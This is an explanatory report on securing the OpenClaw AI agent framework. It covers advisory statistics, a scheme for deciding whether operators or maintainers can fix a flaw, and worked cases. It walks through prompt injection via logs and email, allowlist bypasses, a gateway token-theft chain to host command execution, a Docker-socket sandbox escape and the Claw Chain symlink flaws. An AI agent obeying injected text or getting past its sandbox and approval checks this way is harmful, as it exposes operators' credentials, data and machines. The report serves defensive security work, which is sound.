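# Securing an AI agent framework you did not write: what deployers can fix themselves and what needs the maintainers

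## How agent frameworks work and where their known flaws lie

An AI agent framework is software that connects a language model to tools, files, networks and message channels. The model only produces text, but the framework treats some of that text as requests and carries them out, for example by running a shell command, editing a file or sending a message. It then returns the result to the model, which picks the next step. These frameworks often run on machines that also hold their owners' passwords, documents and logged-in accounts, so a security flaw in a framework can do much more harm than a wrong answer.

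Maintainers and operators share the work of securing a framework. The maintainers write and release the code. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys and configures the framework but does not maintain its code. When a flaw becomes public, the operator can change a setting, close a port or move the agent to a machine with less on it, but the flaw stays in the code until the maintainers fix it, which programmers call fixing it "upstream".

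OpenClaw is the framework whose flaws are best documented. It appeared in November 2025 as Clawdbot, became Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, and was renamed OpenClaw on 29 January. Within weeks it gained more than 100,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub and also attracted security researchers. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) counted 470 published notices of flaws from 31 January to 15 April.

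### One request, from message to command

Suppose a colleague asks an OpenClaw agent on Slack to check last night's error logs and report what broke. The message first reaches a channel adapter, the code that links OpenClaw to one messaging platform. The adapter checks the sender against an allowlist (the operator's list of people who may use the agent), identifies which conversation the message belongs to, and passes the message to the gateway's queue. The version that Suwansathit and colleagues studied had 15 adapters, each with its own code for checking senders.

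OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes one central process per machine, the gateway, which manages every messaging connection. By default, it listens only on a local address that other computers cannot reach. The operator's apps connect to it, and so do "nodes", which are devices that carry out commands for the agent. A connecting program normally has to present a token or password, and a new device also needs a one-time approval called pairing, though the gateway can automatically approve connections from its own machine.

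The adapter checks who may talk to the agent, and the gateway checks which programs may control the framework. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* treats any caller who has authenticated to the gateway as a trusted operator, and says that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority to use them.

Next the runtime, the part that manages the model, assembles the context window, which is all the text the model will read for this turn. The window opens with the system prompt, which, according to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, combines a base prompt, the text of the agent's skills, and standing files from the workspace. A skill is an installable package of instructions, and sometimes code, that extends an agent. The window also contains the earlier conversation and the colleague's message. In the version under study, a stranger's skill entered the window with the same standing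 as the operator's own instructions, and nothing verified a signature on it. That version lacked a provenance check, which establishes where code, an instruction or a message came from and whether anyone has altered it.

The model can now reply in words or request a tool call, which is a structured message naming a tool and its arguments. Here it requests the `exec` tool with a shell command that reads the log. Before anything runs, the request should meet a permission gate, a check that allows each action the agent requests, refuses it or refers it to a person. OpenClaw layers several of these gates. Its tool policy determines which tools the agent has, but it filters them by name. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* warns that denying the file-writing tools does not make the agent read-only if `exec` is still available, because a shell command can also write files. Operators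 can also add their own check at a hook, a point where the framework calls code the operator supplies. OpenClaw has a hook just before each tool call, and code there can block the call.

OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes a further check on commands that would run on the host machine. OpenClaw can compare each command with a list of permitted programs and ask a person to approve anything not on it. In the default setup for a single trusted operator, it does neither, and host commands run without a prompt. OpenClaw documents this as intentional.

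Finally, the command runs either directly on the host, with the same access as the framework's own process, or in a sandbox, an enclosed environment such as a container or virtual machine that limits what a process can reach. Operators can add egress control, which restricts the outside addresses a process may contact, so that a command that has read a secret has fewer places to send it. These protections help only if they are switched on. OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, added a sandbox for untrusted code that is off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register.

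The contents of the log then go back into the context window, where the model reads them, and the cycle repeats until it can answer the colleague. OpenClaw saves the exchange, so what the agent read today can still be in its context tomorrow.

Other frameworks follow much the same cycle. Strands Agents' *Agent loop* describes it as reasoning, tool selection, tool execution and then back to reasoning. Hermes Agent, documented in Nous Research's *Agent loop*, also has a gateway and points at which a person can approve an action. Both frameworks have most of OpenClaw's stages, under other names and with different defaults.

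### Why text can trigger actions

An error log contains text that outsiders supplied, such as the address they requested and the headers their browser sent. If one of them writes an instruction there, the model reads it in the same context window as the colleague's request and may follow it. In this attack, called prompt injection, an attacker places text in material the agent reads to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. One of the OpenClaw advisories concerns log headers that went into the context word for word, which exposed the agent to this attack.

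In ordinary software, the code determines what the program does, so an attacker who cannot change the code has to find a mistake in how it handles input. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that in an agent framework the model's output is itself a control signal, so anything that influences the model can trigger a command. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to the workflow, which programmers mostly set in advance in traditional software, while an agent can choose its steps as it goes, partly based on what it has just read. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) conclude in their survey, *SoK*, that the model is an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs validation before it runs. OpenClaw's maintainers similarly tell operators in their trust model to assume that the AI model can be manipulated and to limit the damage when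 it is.

This is hard for a permission gate to catch because the injected request looks like any other. Reading a log and sending a Slack message are both allowed, and a gate that checks each call separately cannot detect that a stranger's sentence prompted the message.

Ordinary flaws, such as an exposed port, also become worse in an agent framework. Waqas (2026), in *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Lets Malicious Websites Hijack OpenClaw AI Agents*, reported a network configuration error in NemoClaw, NVIDIA's package for OpenClaw agents. The error let malicious websites reach the local server that runs the model and alter the template around its prompts, which allowed an attacker to plant lasting instructions in the agent.

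### Advisories, CVE numbers and severity scores

An advisory is a published notice of a security flaw, usually with a severity, the affected versions and a fixed version. For example, OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr*, an advisory for OpenClaw, gives the fixed version (2026.4.23), describes the repair, identifies the code change and rates the flaw's severity as high. "GHSA" is GitHub's own label. Many flaws also have a CVE number, which comes from a shared international catalogue and lets different databases refer to the same flaw. Someone other than the maintainers can assign this number. In the record that GCVE's *CVE-2026-53806* (2026) reproduces, the security firm VulnCheck assigned it, and the entry links to OpenClaw's own advisory.

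Severity is usually scored from 0 to 10 under a standard called CVSS, with scores labeled low below 4, medium or moderate below 7, high below 9, and critical from 9 up. The score combines how hard the flaw is to exploit with how much harm follows. It doesn't account for a particular operator's setup. It also rates one flaw at a time, which matters a good deal in agent frameworks because attackers can combine flaws. Suwansathit and colleagues traced three OpenClaw flaws, each rated moderate or high by itself. Two let a caller choose where the gateway's client connected and so collect its access token. The third let anyone with the token rewrite the list of approved commands. Together, the flaws let an attacker go from a single tool call to running arbitrary commands on the host.

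An upstream fix is a change to the framework's own code that removes a flaw. An operator-side control is a defence the operator can adopt without a change to that code. A workaround is an operator-side control used against one known flaw until the upstream fix is installed. Residual exposure is whatever an attacker can still do after the chosen controls are in place.

### The 470 advisories

Suwansathit and colleagues sorted the advisories by attack surface, the interface through which an attacker can interact with the system, and cross-referenced the surfaces with the stages of an attack, from first access to final impact. For selected flaws, they compared the code before and after the fix to show what the developers had assumed. Their table compares two snapshots.

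| Attack surface | What it covers | April 2026 (470 advisories) | February 2026 (190 advisories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Connections, tokens and roles at the central process | 121 (25.7%) | 40 |
| Channels | Sender checks and incoming messages on 15 platforms | 119 (25.3%) | 35 |
| Command policy | Allowlists and approvals for shell commands | 77 (16.4%) | 46 |
| Tool dispatch | The step from the model's request to a running tool | 69 (14.7%) | 40 |
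| Container boundary | The sandbox around tool execution | 39 (8.3%) | 17 |
| Plugins and skills | Installation of third-party extensions | 28 (6.0%) | 7 |
| Context window | Everything the model reads | 11 (2.3%) | 5 |
| Host system | Shell, files and network of the machine | 3 (0.6%) | 0 |
| Model provider | The link to the company or server running the model | 2 (0.4%) | 0 |
| Between agents | Messages from one agent to another | 1 (0.2%) | 0 |

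The gateway and the channels together account for 240 advisories, just over half. The gateway also has the most serious ones, with 7 critical and 47 high. Much of this comes from doing familiar security checks badly or inconsistently, such as verifying who is connecting, who sent a message, and whether they are allowed to do what they ask. Because the adapters' developers worked separately, several adapters repeated the mistake of accepting a display name, which any user can change, as proof of identity.

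The flaws in command policy have a narrower cause. OpenClaw tried to judge a command from its text, but there are many ways to write a command so that its text is misleading. At the container boundary, by contrast, the framework enforced nothing itself and relied on how someone had configured the container software.

The count of 11 context-window advisories should not reassure anyone, because OpenClaw's maintainers do not accept prompt injection alone as a vulnerability. The list includes this characteristic weakness of agents only when it occurs with another failure.

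Anyone quoting the paper should check which snapshot a number comes from, because several of the detailed breakdowns still use the 190 advisories from February. For instance, the paper attributes 13 channel advisories to changeable sender names, but that is 13 of February's 35, and nobody has published the matching figure for the 119. Its discussion of skills likewise gives 7 advisories, while the full corpus has 28. Command policy also fell from first to third in the ranking between the snapshots, even though its count rose by 31.

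### A second count, by type of weakness

In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) studied users' reports instead. They searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026, plus 358 OpenClaw issues on GitHub with a security label, and kept the 162 posts and 180 issues that described a concrete concern. They then matched each report to the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. A report could match more than one type of weakness, and they counted 521 instances of 59 types.

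Access failures are the most common flaw, with 184 instances (35.3%). The next most common are exposure of sensitive data (96), injection (87) and unsafe execution, which includes untrusted skills (61). Poorly protected secrets account for 35 instances, network exposure for 22, and runaway resource use and weak monitoring for 18 each.

The 35.3% figure is not directly comparable with the 51% for gateway and channels, because the first classifies problems by cause and the second by where they occur. An access failure, for example, can occur at the gateway, in a tool or at the edge of a container. The studies broadly agree that the largest group of problems concerns who may do what. Their agreement lends that finding some support because the two sets of evidence have so little in common.

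Injection makes up 16.7% of the user-side instances, against 2.3% of advisories at the context window. The gap is partly due to the wider user-side category, which includes ordinary failures to validate input. The maintainers' rule about prompt injection probably also contributes, since it doesn't apply to Reddit users.

Akhond and colleagues coded their data carefully. Two people judged every item independently and agreed exactly on 96.6% of them, whereas the advisory study reports no such figure. Their evidence is weaker, though, because they did not test whether the reported weaknesses were exploitable, and 329 of the 521 instances came from Reddit. The Reddit posts averaged about two labels each, while the more technical GitHub issues averaged barely one. The Reddit posts are still useful to operators because they describe gateways left open to the internet, sandboxes switched off and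 passwords in plain text files. These are often configuration problems that operators can fix without waiting for anyone, and many of them will never receive an advisory.

### What the counts cannot show

Advisories cover only the flaws that people have looked for and found. The 470 advisories came in three waves: 73 from a coordinated audit up to mid-February, 150 in the last twelve days of that month, and 247 more by mid-April, as more researchers joined and the project's process for handling reports matured. The security firm Trail of Bits later examined the code with AI assistance and confirmed 24 more flaws, 2 of them high severity and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). The maintainers fixed the actionable ones, so the audit made the software safer even though it raised the count of known flaws. A framework with few advisories may simply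 not have been examined by many people.

The totals also vary by source. Watchstack, a vulnerability tracker, listed 992 OpenClaw CVEs when its newest entry dated from 16 June 2026. Radical Notion's *npm openclaw Vulnerabilities* lists 401. Corgea's list includes entries headed "Duplicate Advisory" and others without a CVE number. Socket, a software security company, cites a 2026 study of more than 288,000 GitHub advisories, of which GitHub had reviewed only about 8%.

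A large total also doesn't mean many break-ins. Both trackers show no OpenClaw flaws in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, and they list public exploit code for 8 and 11 flaws respectively. That is mildly good news, but the catalogue only covers recorded flaws with confirmed exploitation. A malicious skill can get a user to install malware without exploiting any flaw in the code, and that attack would not appear there.

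The April corpus is also becoming outdated. OpenClaw has since had its largest release, and new flaws keep appearing in areas where earlier ones were found. For example, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026) records a high-severity missing authorization check in OpenClaw's Slack component from late September.

All of this concerns OpenClaw, but evidence from other projects shows that its developers are not uniquely careless. Dehghantanha cites an earlier study that found 19 flaws allowing remote code execution across 11 frameworks. In October 2026, The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026) described a patched flaw in the coding agent OpenCode that could let a malicious tool server run code on a developer's Windows machine during sign-in. OpenClaw's percentages do not carry over to other frameworks, however. For example, a coding agent that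 takes requests only from a terminal has no channel adapters, which account for a quarter of OpenClaw's advisories, while its tool connections may deserve far more attention than OpenClaw's figures suggest.

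## Deciding who can fix a given flaw

An operator who reads a new advisory has to decide whether to change a setting, switch something off or wait for the maintainers. The facts needed to decide are usually in the description of the flaw, the list of affected packages and the code change that fixed it. The severity score is not enough, and the database fields for workarounds and solutions are often blank. For example, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-26322* (2026), a record of a flaw in OpenClaw's gateway, shows "No workaround given by the vendor" and "No solution given by the vendor", although its description explains what the maintainers changed in version 2026.2.14.

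Four questions help deployers use those facts to decide who can fix a flaw. The questions and the four classes they lead to are original to this report, not an established standard. They should work for any framework whose advisories explain the cause of a flaw.

1. Does every route to the flaw pass a point the operator controls?
2. Does the defence need information that only the framework has, such as who originated a message?
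3. Can the operator switch off the affected feature?
4. Do the maintainers regard it as a flaw at all?

### Working through the questions

A setting removes a flaw only if attackers cannot get round it. There have been at least two ways past OpenClaw's allowlist of Telegram users, and making the list stricter would not close either. GitLab's *GHSA-h656-5vcf-cm23* (2026) describes versions that downloaded the media in a private message and wrote it to disk before checking the sender, so someone not on the list could still trigger the download. GitLab's *GHSA-w5ww-7chg-mxcq* (2026), from July, concerns interactive callbacks, the events that buttons in a chat send back to a bot. A Telegram user able to invoke an affected callback could pass as an authorised sender before OpenClaw applied its list of people allowed to give commands.

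Other defences need information that stays inside the framework. OpenClaw agents can send each other messages, and Suwansathit and colleagues found that earlier versions stored these messages in the receiving agent's history exactly as if a person had typed them. An operator's filter at Slack or on the network cannot tell the two apart, because messages between agents don't pass through either place, so the maintainers had to add a label recording each message's origin.

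Switching off a feature is cruder and often works better. Ten of the advisories in the February snapshot concern browser automation, six of them high severity, and many agents don't need a browser. But the operator has to switch off the browser service itself, because a rule that only forbids the agent to browse would leave some of these flaws open to attack. Those flaws were connection points that required no login, so an attacker could use them without going through the agent.

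Waiting for a fix makes sense only if the maintainers consider the behaviour a flaw, because they won't change behaviour they consider intended, however much harm an attacker could do with it.

The answers sort a flaw into one of four classes:

- **Removed by configuration.** The operator controls a point on every route, and can set the right rule there with the information available at that point.
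- **Removed by disabling a feature.** No setting is enough, but the operator can do without the feature.
- **Contained but still present.** The operator needs the feature, and can cut some of the routes or block a later step of the attack without also blocking ordinary use.
- **Fixable only upstream.** None of the above works.

"Removed" means nobody can reach the flaw in that deployment. The faulty code remains and becomes reachable again if someone reverses the setting, so the operator should still install the upstream fix. Moving the agent to a machine with little on it limits the harm from almost any flaw, so it does not affect how flaws are sorted by who can fix them.

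### Where each attack surface usually falls

The table applies the test to the attack surfaces in the OpenClaw corpus. It is based on the flaws whose causes Suwansathit and colleagues describe, not all 470 advisories, so it gives only a first idea of what to expect from a new advisory. Most surfaces contain flaws of several classes.

| Attack surface | Usual class | What the operator can do | What only the maintainers can do |
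|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Contained but still present | Keep it on the local address and restrict outbound connections | Check addresses, tokens and roles correctly |
| Channels | Varies by adapter | List permanent IDs where the adapter handles them safely; remove unused adapters | Stop accepting changeable names; verify incoming requests on every route |
| Command policy | Removed by disabling a feature, otherwise contained | Deny `exec`, or confine it to a sandbox | Interpret commands the way the shell does |
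| Tool dispatch | Removed by disabling a feature | Turn off unused tools and the services behind them | Check file paths and web addresses before using them |
| Container boundary | Removed by configuration | Share nothing sensitive with the container and protect its settings | Reject dangerous settings |
| Plugins and skills | Removed by disabling a feature | Install none, or only ones someone has reviewed | Verify packages at installation |
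| Context window | Contained but still present | Limit whose text the agent reads and what it can do afterwards | Keep outsiders' text out of the system prompt |
| Between agents | Removed by disabling a feature | Turn off messaging between agents | Label each message's origin |
| Host system and model provider | Not sorted | Judge each case separately | Judge each case separately |

The host system and the model provider have five advisories between them, which is too few to generalise from.

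The container row is the most debatable. In the published case, OpenClaw passed its sandbox settings to the container software Docker without checking them. A setting could therefore share Docker's control socket with the container, and a process inside could use the socket to start new containers with full access to the host. An operator who never shares the socket may still be exposed, because Suwansathit and colleagues identify three ways an attacker could change the setting: a malicious plugin, a tampered configuration file, or an agent session that can write to the configuration. The operator has to close all three before this flaw counts as removed. If the agent must be able to edit its own configuration, the flaw does not count as contained either.

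The maintainers' fix added 691 lines and removed 6, mostly to refuse dangerous settings. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, operators can no longer disable the resulting list of forbidden system and credential paths.

### The same mistake in two adapters

Two adapters with almost identical flaws can fall into different classes. The Telegram and Nextcloud Talk adapters both accepted a changeable name as proof of identity. The obvious remedy, putting permanent IDs in the allowlist instead, should work on Telegram but does not work on Nextcloud Talk.

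Telegram gives each account a permanent numeric ID, and users can add a username. According to Telegram's *FAQ*, ordinary usernames go to whoever claims them first, and owners can sell the "collectible" kind. An operator who puts `@alice` on an allowlist may therefore admit a stranger who later acquires that name. Before the fix, OpenClaw's adapter checked the allowlist for the sender's numeric ID and, if it found no match, for the sender's username, ignoring capitalization and a leading @ sign.

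If the list holds only numeric IDs, the second comparison can succeed only for a sender whose username is identical to one of those IDs. Telegram's official pages don't settle whether such a username is allowed. The FAQ permits letters, digits and underscores, and *account.checkUsername*, a reference page for developers, adds a length of 5 to 32 characters. A nine-digit ID would satisfy both. However, an unofficial username checker on GitHub rejects any name that starts with a digit, and a guide by Telerank, also unofficial, gives the same rule. An operator can check by typing a listed ID into Telegram's username field, which marks invalid names immediately.

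On that evidence, using numeric IDs very probably fixes the identity flaw in an unpatched version, so it counts as a flaw that deployers can fix through configuration. The media downloads and button callbacks described above needed separate fixes.

OSV's *GHSA-mj5r-hh7j-4gxf* (2026) describes the upstream fix. From version 2026.2.14, the adapter accepts only numeric IDs, and a repair command tries to convert old entries. The command looks up each username on Telegram, which presumably returns the account that holds the name at the time of the repair. If someone else has since taken the username, the command would add that person's permanent ID to the allowlist, so each converted ID is worth confirming with the person it is meant to admit.

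Nextcloud Talk is the chat service of Nextcloud, a collaboration platform that organisations can host themselves. Each user has a permanent ID and a display name that they can change at any time. The old adapter checked the allowlist for the sender's ID and then for the sender's display name.

Suppose the list contains only `alice`, the permanent ID of a trusted colleague. An attacker with an ordinary account changes their display name to "alice" and sends the agent a message. The attacker's ID doesn't match the entry, but their display name does, so the second comparison succeeds. Listing permanent IDs does not help, because a display name can copy any of them. Telegram's naming rules appear to keep usernames and IDs apart, but Nextcloud has no such separation for the operator to rely on.

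Automated advice can miss this. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-28474* (2026) includes AI-generated recommendations for the Nextcloud flaw. One is to list permanent identifiers, but the published code shows that this would fail. Another is to stop users from changing their display names. This is more promising, but only operators who also administer the Nextcloud server can do it, and they would need to check the names already in use. The record mentions no test of either recommendation.

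The only mitigation in OSV's *GHSA-r5h9-vjqc-hq3r* (2026) is an upgrade to version 2026.2.6 of the adapter. In a small fix, the maintainers deleted the display name from the comparison and from the three places in the code that supplied it.

The adapter is an optional plugin, so an operator who doesn't need the channel can uninstall it. If the operator needs the channel and does not run the Nextcloud server, only the maintainers can fix the flaw. Later controls help little, because the rest of the framework treats an attacker who has passed the allowlist as an authorised colleague, and blocking a command for the attacker also blocks it for the real colleague.

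Deployers could not have learned any of this from the severity scores. Both flaws let an unauthorised person give the agent instructions, but under the same version of the CVSS standard, the Telegram flaw scores 6.9 and the Nextcloud flaw 9.3. The scores differ only because of how much harm was assumed for each flaw.

The OpenClaw security guide lists eight channels, including Slack, Discord and Microsoft Teams, on which an operator can still turn on name matching with a setting whose name begins with "dangerously". On those channels, the maintainers have turned a flaw in the code into a configuration choice, and operators are responsible for leaving the setting off.

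### Cutting the gateway chain

The chain of three flaws that lets a single tool call run commands on the host is a harder case, because the operator can interrupt it but cannot remove any of the faulty code.

A caller could make OpenClaw's gateway client connect to a different server through either the code that sends outbound messages or a tool available to the agent. Through the tool, a model under an attacker's influence could supply the server's address. The client sends its access token while opening the connection, so an attacker's server could obtain the token just by receiving the connection attempt. The attacker could then use the token to connect to the real gateway as an operator and call a command that rewrites the list of approved programs on a connected node. The node would then run any program the attacker had added.

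Deployers should check for the fixes by version number and code change, because the advisory labels in the literature are unreliable. Suwansathit and colleagues file the address flaws under GHSA-g8p2, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-26322* (2026) links the code change for the first of them to a different advisory, GHSA-g6q9, and to release 2026.2.14. GHSA-g8p2 covers a separate flaw that allows token theft through the operator's browser. The paper's label for the last step is also doubtful, because GCVE's *GHSA-GV46-4XFQ-JV58* (2026) describes an attacker who skips the approval check by inserting internal control fields into a request, rather than by rewriting the list of approved programs.

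How easily an outsider could start the chain is also debatable. According to GCVE's *GHSA-G6Q9-8FVW-F7RF* (2026), the attacker must be able to invoke a tool that accepts an address, which authenticated operators and trusted automation can typically do. But the agent is part of that trusted automation and reads text from strangers, so an outsider might be able to invoke the tool through it.

Blocking outbound connections from the gateway's machine to anything but the model provider and the messaging platforms stops the theft of the token, because the client cannot reach the attacker's server. The block does not affect traffic that stays inside the machine. GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026), an advisory from July, describes another OpenClaw feature that could send gateway credentials to a local address chosen by the model. To collect them, an attacker would presumably need a program already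 listening on that machine, which makes the attack considerably harder but not impossible.

Binding the gateway to the local machine stops an attacker on another computer from connecting, even with a valid stolen token. This is the default, so many operators have this protection without having chosen it.

Local binding does not prevent the browser theft. OpenClaw's Control UI, the web page through which an operator manages the gateway, took a gateway address from the link that opened it and immediately sent the stored token there. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) notes that the attack works even if the gateway listens only locally, because the victim's browser makes the outbound connection. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), discussing the same CVE, points out that the browser rule separating one website from another does not block WebSocket connections (lasting two-way links between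 programs) to the local machine. A malicious page can therefore use the browser to reach a gateway that no outside computer can reach directly. Blocking outbound connections from a server does not help if the browser runs on the operator's laptop.

The two controls therefore break the published chain in two places, which contains the flaws but doesn't remove them. Removing them required changes to the code. According to the OpenCVE record, from version 2026.2.14 a tool can direct the client only to the gateway's own port on the local machine or to a remote gateway that the operator has configured. For the last step in the chain, the maintainers removed the approval-list commands from the set that a gateway client can call on a node and added a separate check that refuses them.

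An operator could hardly have imposed the same restriction from outside, because the attacker's request carried a valid token and used a command that the gateway offered. But an operator can remove the node, as OpenClaw's security guide recommends for Macs that do not need remote execution. Without a connected node, the last step of the attack has no target.

In a default installation, though, the last step, rewriting the approval list, adds little, because anyone with the token counts as a trusted operator and host commands already run without approval. The attacker can tell the agent to run a command, or change the sandbox and tool settings, as the GitLab record for the browser theft describes. Rewriting the list matters mainly against operators who have turned approvals on, who are the more careful ones. Either way, the attack depends on the token, so protecting it matters more than having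 an elaborate approval list.

### Risks that will not get a patch

OpenClaw's maintainers deliberately treat a token holder as a trusted operator. They document this assumption, along with a list of reports they close without action. Under their trust model, one gateway serves one trusted operator, or a team whose members trust each other. Anyone who can edit the gateway's configuration files also counts as trusted. Sandboxing and approval prompts for host commands are off by default. Prompt injection is in scope only when the attack also gets past a policy, a login check or a sandbox.

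If several agents share an OpenClaw gateway, any of them that has tools and runs outside a sandbox can, by default, read and search the other agents' conversations and send those agents messages. A company that gives its personnel and engineering departments separate agents on one gateway has therefore not separated their data. OpenClaw's audit command reports this default as information, and as a warning only if it detects signs that people with different levels of trust share the gateway.

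The allowlist has a similar gap. It controls who can trigger the agent, but quoted messages and thread history from people not on the list still enter the context by default. OpenClaw's security guide classifies reports of this as hardening suggestions, and deployers can filter such text with the `contextVisibility` setting.

The maintainers draw the line here partly because they built OpenClaw as a personal assistant for a user who controls both the agent and the machine. They also cite their experience that most failures are mundane cases in which someone messages the bot and it does what they ask. They therefore tell operators to decide first who can talk to the agent and then where it can act.

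The maintainers also have a technical reason for not treating command approvals as a security boundary. An approval covers the exact request and, where possible, one local file, but OpenClaw cannot trace every way an interpreter might load more code. The maintainers advise people who need protection from hostile users to run separate gateways, ideally under separate system accounts or on separate machines.

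This position is coherent for the deployment it describes, but many deployments are different. Li and colleagues cite checks from late March 2026 that found more than 500,000 OpenClaw instances reachable from the internet. Only about 3% of them (over 15,000) were open to known remote attacks, but the total suggests that many operators have left the local setup for which the maintainers chose the defaults.

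The critics' other objection applies even to a careful person running OpenClaw alone. The agent can read private data, take in text from outsiders and send messages out. Li and colleagues argue that this combination makes prompt injection amount to an authorization bypass, because a sentence in an email can make the agent act with the operator's authority. An operator who trusts everyone with access to the gateway still has no reason to trust everyone who sends them email. Suwansathit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the code, where one component after another assumes its input comes from a trusted source. They consider this assumption defensible in a closed system, but OpenClaw is not a closed system.

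The critics have the better argument about the size of the risk, and the maintainers more or less concede it by advising people to assume the model has been manipulated. Their refusal to issue advisories for prompt injection alone is easier to defend. Li and colleagues describe separating instructions from data as an unsolved problem, so the maintainers would have no patched version to list in an advisory.

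The defaults are different because the maintainers could switch on the sandbox and the approval prompts in their next release. It is uncertain how much the prompts would help. Li and colleagues cite a Microsoft assessment which found that most users set approvals to "allow always" for convenience. A sandbox depends less on users' patience, so the case for turning it on by default is stronger.

What the maintainers regard as intended also changes over time. The Telegram adapter's tests once confirmed that username matching worked. Matching was later treated as a vulnerability, and the fix reversed the expected test result. The adapter for Twilio, a telephone and messaging service, had an option to skip the verification of incoming requests, which its documentation called "less secure". The option later became the subject of an advisory, and the maintainers deleted the code. An operator who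 kept the option off because of the documentation would have been protected from this flaw months earlier.

Operators are responsible for risks of this kind and will not be notified of them. The risks have no CVE number and no fixed version, so a scanner that compares version numbers cannot detect them. Recent advisories make the boundary easier to find. OpenClaw's July advisories include a paragraph stating that authenticated operators, installed plugins and intentional local execution remain trusted unless an attack crosses a separate boundary. That paragraph is the place to look for the maintainers' answer to the fourth question.

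For the rest, OpenClaw's security guide offers a strict starting configuration. It keeps the gateway local, requires a long random token, and disables the shell, file and automation tools until the operator restores them for agents that need them. The command `openclaw sandbox explain` shows where the agent's commands will run, which is useful because an operator can fill in all the sandbox's settings and still have the sandbox switched off.

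Switching frameworks would not necessarily spare the operator this work. Li and colleagues classified eight agent frameworks and found none that both ran on the user's own machine and met the security standard large companies expect. Hermes Agent can run shell commands, file operations and Python code in a separate environment. But according to OpenClaw's documentation, what that code can reach still depends on the tools, shared folders and network rules in force, as it does in OpenClaw. OpenClaw is a competitor of Hermes, but this comparison is hardly controversial.

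### Forking the code

Because OpenClaw is open source, an operator who cannot configure a flaw away and does not want to wait for a fix can fork it, meaning copy the code, change it and run their own version. This also works for defaults and design decisions that the maintainers have declined to change. Li and colleagues name four forks, NanoClaw, ZeroClaw, PicoClaw and Nanobot, that appeared within two weeks in early 2026. They also classified more than 50 OpenClaw derivatives and found that the changes concentrated on security, execution and deployment.

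Making the change is often the easy part. The Nextcloud fix mostly deletes code, and a competent programmer could apply it to an older version in an afternoon. If the maintainers have published the fix but the operator cannot upgrade yet, running the older version with that one fix applied is a reasonable workaround for the few weeks until the next upgrade.

The owner of a permanent fork, however, has to keep up with every later fix. There is no published figure for how much work this takes for an agent framework, but the advisory counts allow a rough estimate. The 470 OpenClaw advisories arrived over 75 days, or about six a day. For each one, the fork's owner has to find out whether their version contains the faulty code, adapt the fix and test the result. If each one takes an hour, that is about 44 hours a week, more than one full-time job.

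An hour is probably too low for many advisories. The sandbox fix needed a new 208-line module, and one repair to the command filter also needed a new module. An hour is too high for advisories about channels or tools that the fork has removed, which is the best argument for making a fork much smaller than the original. The rate may also have fallen since April. Even at a quarter of the estimate, someone would spend more than a day every week on other people's fixes, on top of any work on the change that motivated the fork.

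A fork also misses some security warnings, because advisories identify packages by name and version, and a scanner can't match a package that someone has renamed. OpenClaw's own name change shows the problem. The advisory for the Telegram flaw covers both `openclaw` and the older `clawdbot`, but it gives a fixed version only for `openclaw`. The `clawdbot` entry gives just the last affected version, so anyone still running that package has to notice that the fix exists under another name.

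Forking therefore suits organisations that already employ people to maintain software of this kind, and that object to something the maintainers will not change. After forking, they are responsible for fixing every flaw that only the maintainers could fix before. For a single flaw that the maintainers have acknowledged, uninstalling the affected feature for a week or two is nearly always less work than forking.

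## Responding when a flaw is disclosed

Few operators will want to maintain a fork, so when a flaw becomes public, most need the maintainers' next release and some protection until they have installed it. The response has six steps: finding every installation and its version, judging whether an attacker can reach the flaw, applying a workaround, updating, confirming the fix, and looking for anything an attacker left behind. The order matters because an operator who replaces a stolen password before closing the flaw may lose the new one the same way.

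### The Claw Chain timeline

*Claw Chain* (2026) describes four OpenClaw flaws that the data security company Cyera discovered and that an attacker can combine. The attack starts with hostile code inside OpenShell, one of the sandboxes OpenClaw can use. A malicious plugin or a prompt injection could put that code there.

One of the flaws let that code read files outside the sandbox's folder, and another let it write files there. In both cases, OpenClaw checked that a file was inside the folder and then opened it in a separate step. Between the two steps, an attacker could swap the file for a symbolic link, which points to another location. Since the repair described in GitHub's *GHSA-5h3g-6xhh-rg6p* (2026), OpenClaw verifies the file it has opened before returning any of its contents.

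The third flaw was in the allowlist check for shell commands. According to GitHub's *GHSA-X3H8-JRGH-P8JX* (2026), the shell expanded part of the text after the check, so an approved command could look safer than what the shell would run. Cyera found that this could reveal API keys, the credentials that programs use for online services. The fourth, recorded in OSV's *CVE-2026-44118* (2026), involved a connection open only to programs on the same machine. A program with a valid token could label its request as the owner's, and OpenClaw accepted the label. That gave the program control of the gateway's configuration and scheduled tasks.

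The maintainers fixed all four flaws in version 2026.4.22. Most of the dates below come from two records of the writing flaw, VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.4.22* (2026) and GitHub's *GHSA-wppj-c6mr-83jj* (2026). The March entry comes from GitHub's *GHSA-9p3r-hh9g-5cmg* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 March | The maintainers fix a similar but separate file-reading flaw, CVE-2026-41296, in version 2026.3.31 |
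| April | Cyera reports the four Claw Chain flaws to the maintainers |
| 23 April | The fixes are public |
| 4 May | GitHub's reviewed database lists the two file flaws and the allowlist flaw |
| 6 May | CVE records appear for the writing flaw and the false-owner flaw |
| 7 May | CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, notes no exploitation of the writing flaw |
| By 13 May | VulnCheck raises the writing flaw's score from medium to high |
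| 15 May | Cyera publishes its report |

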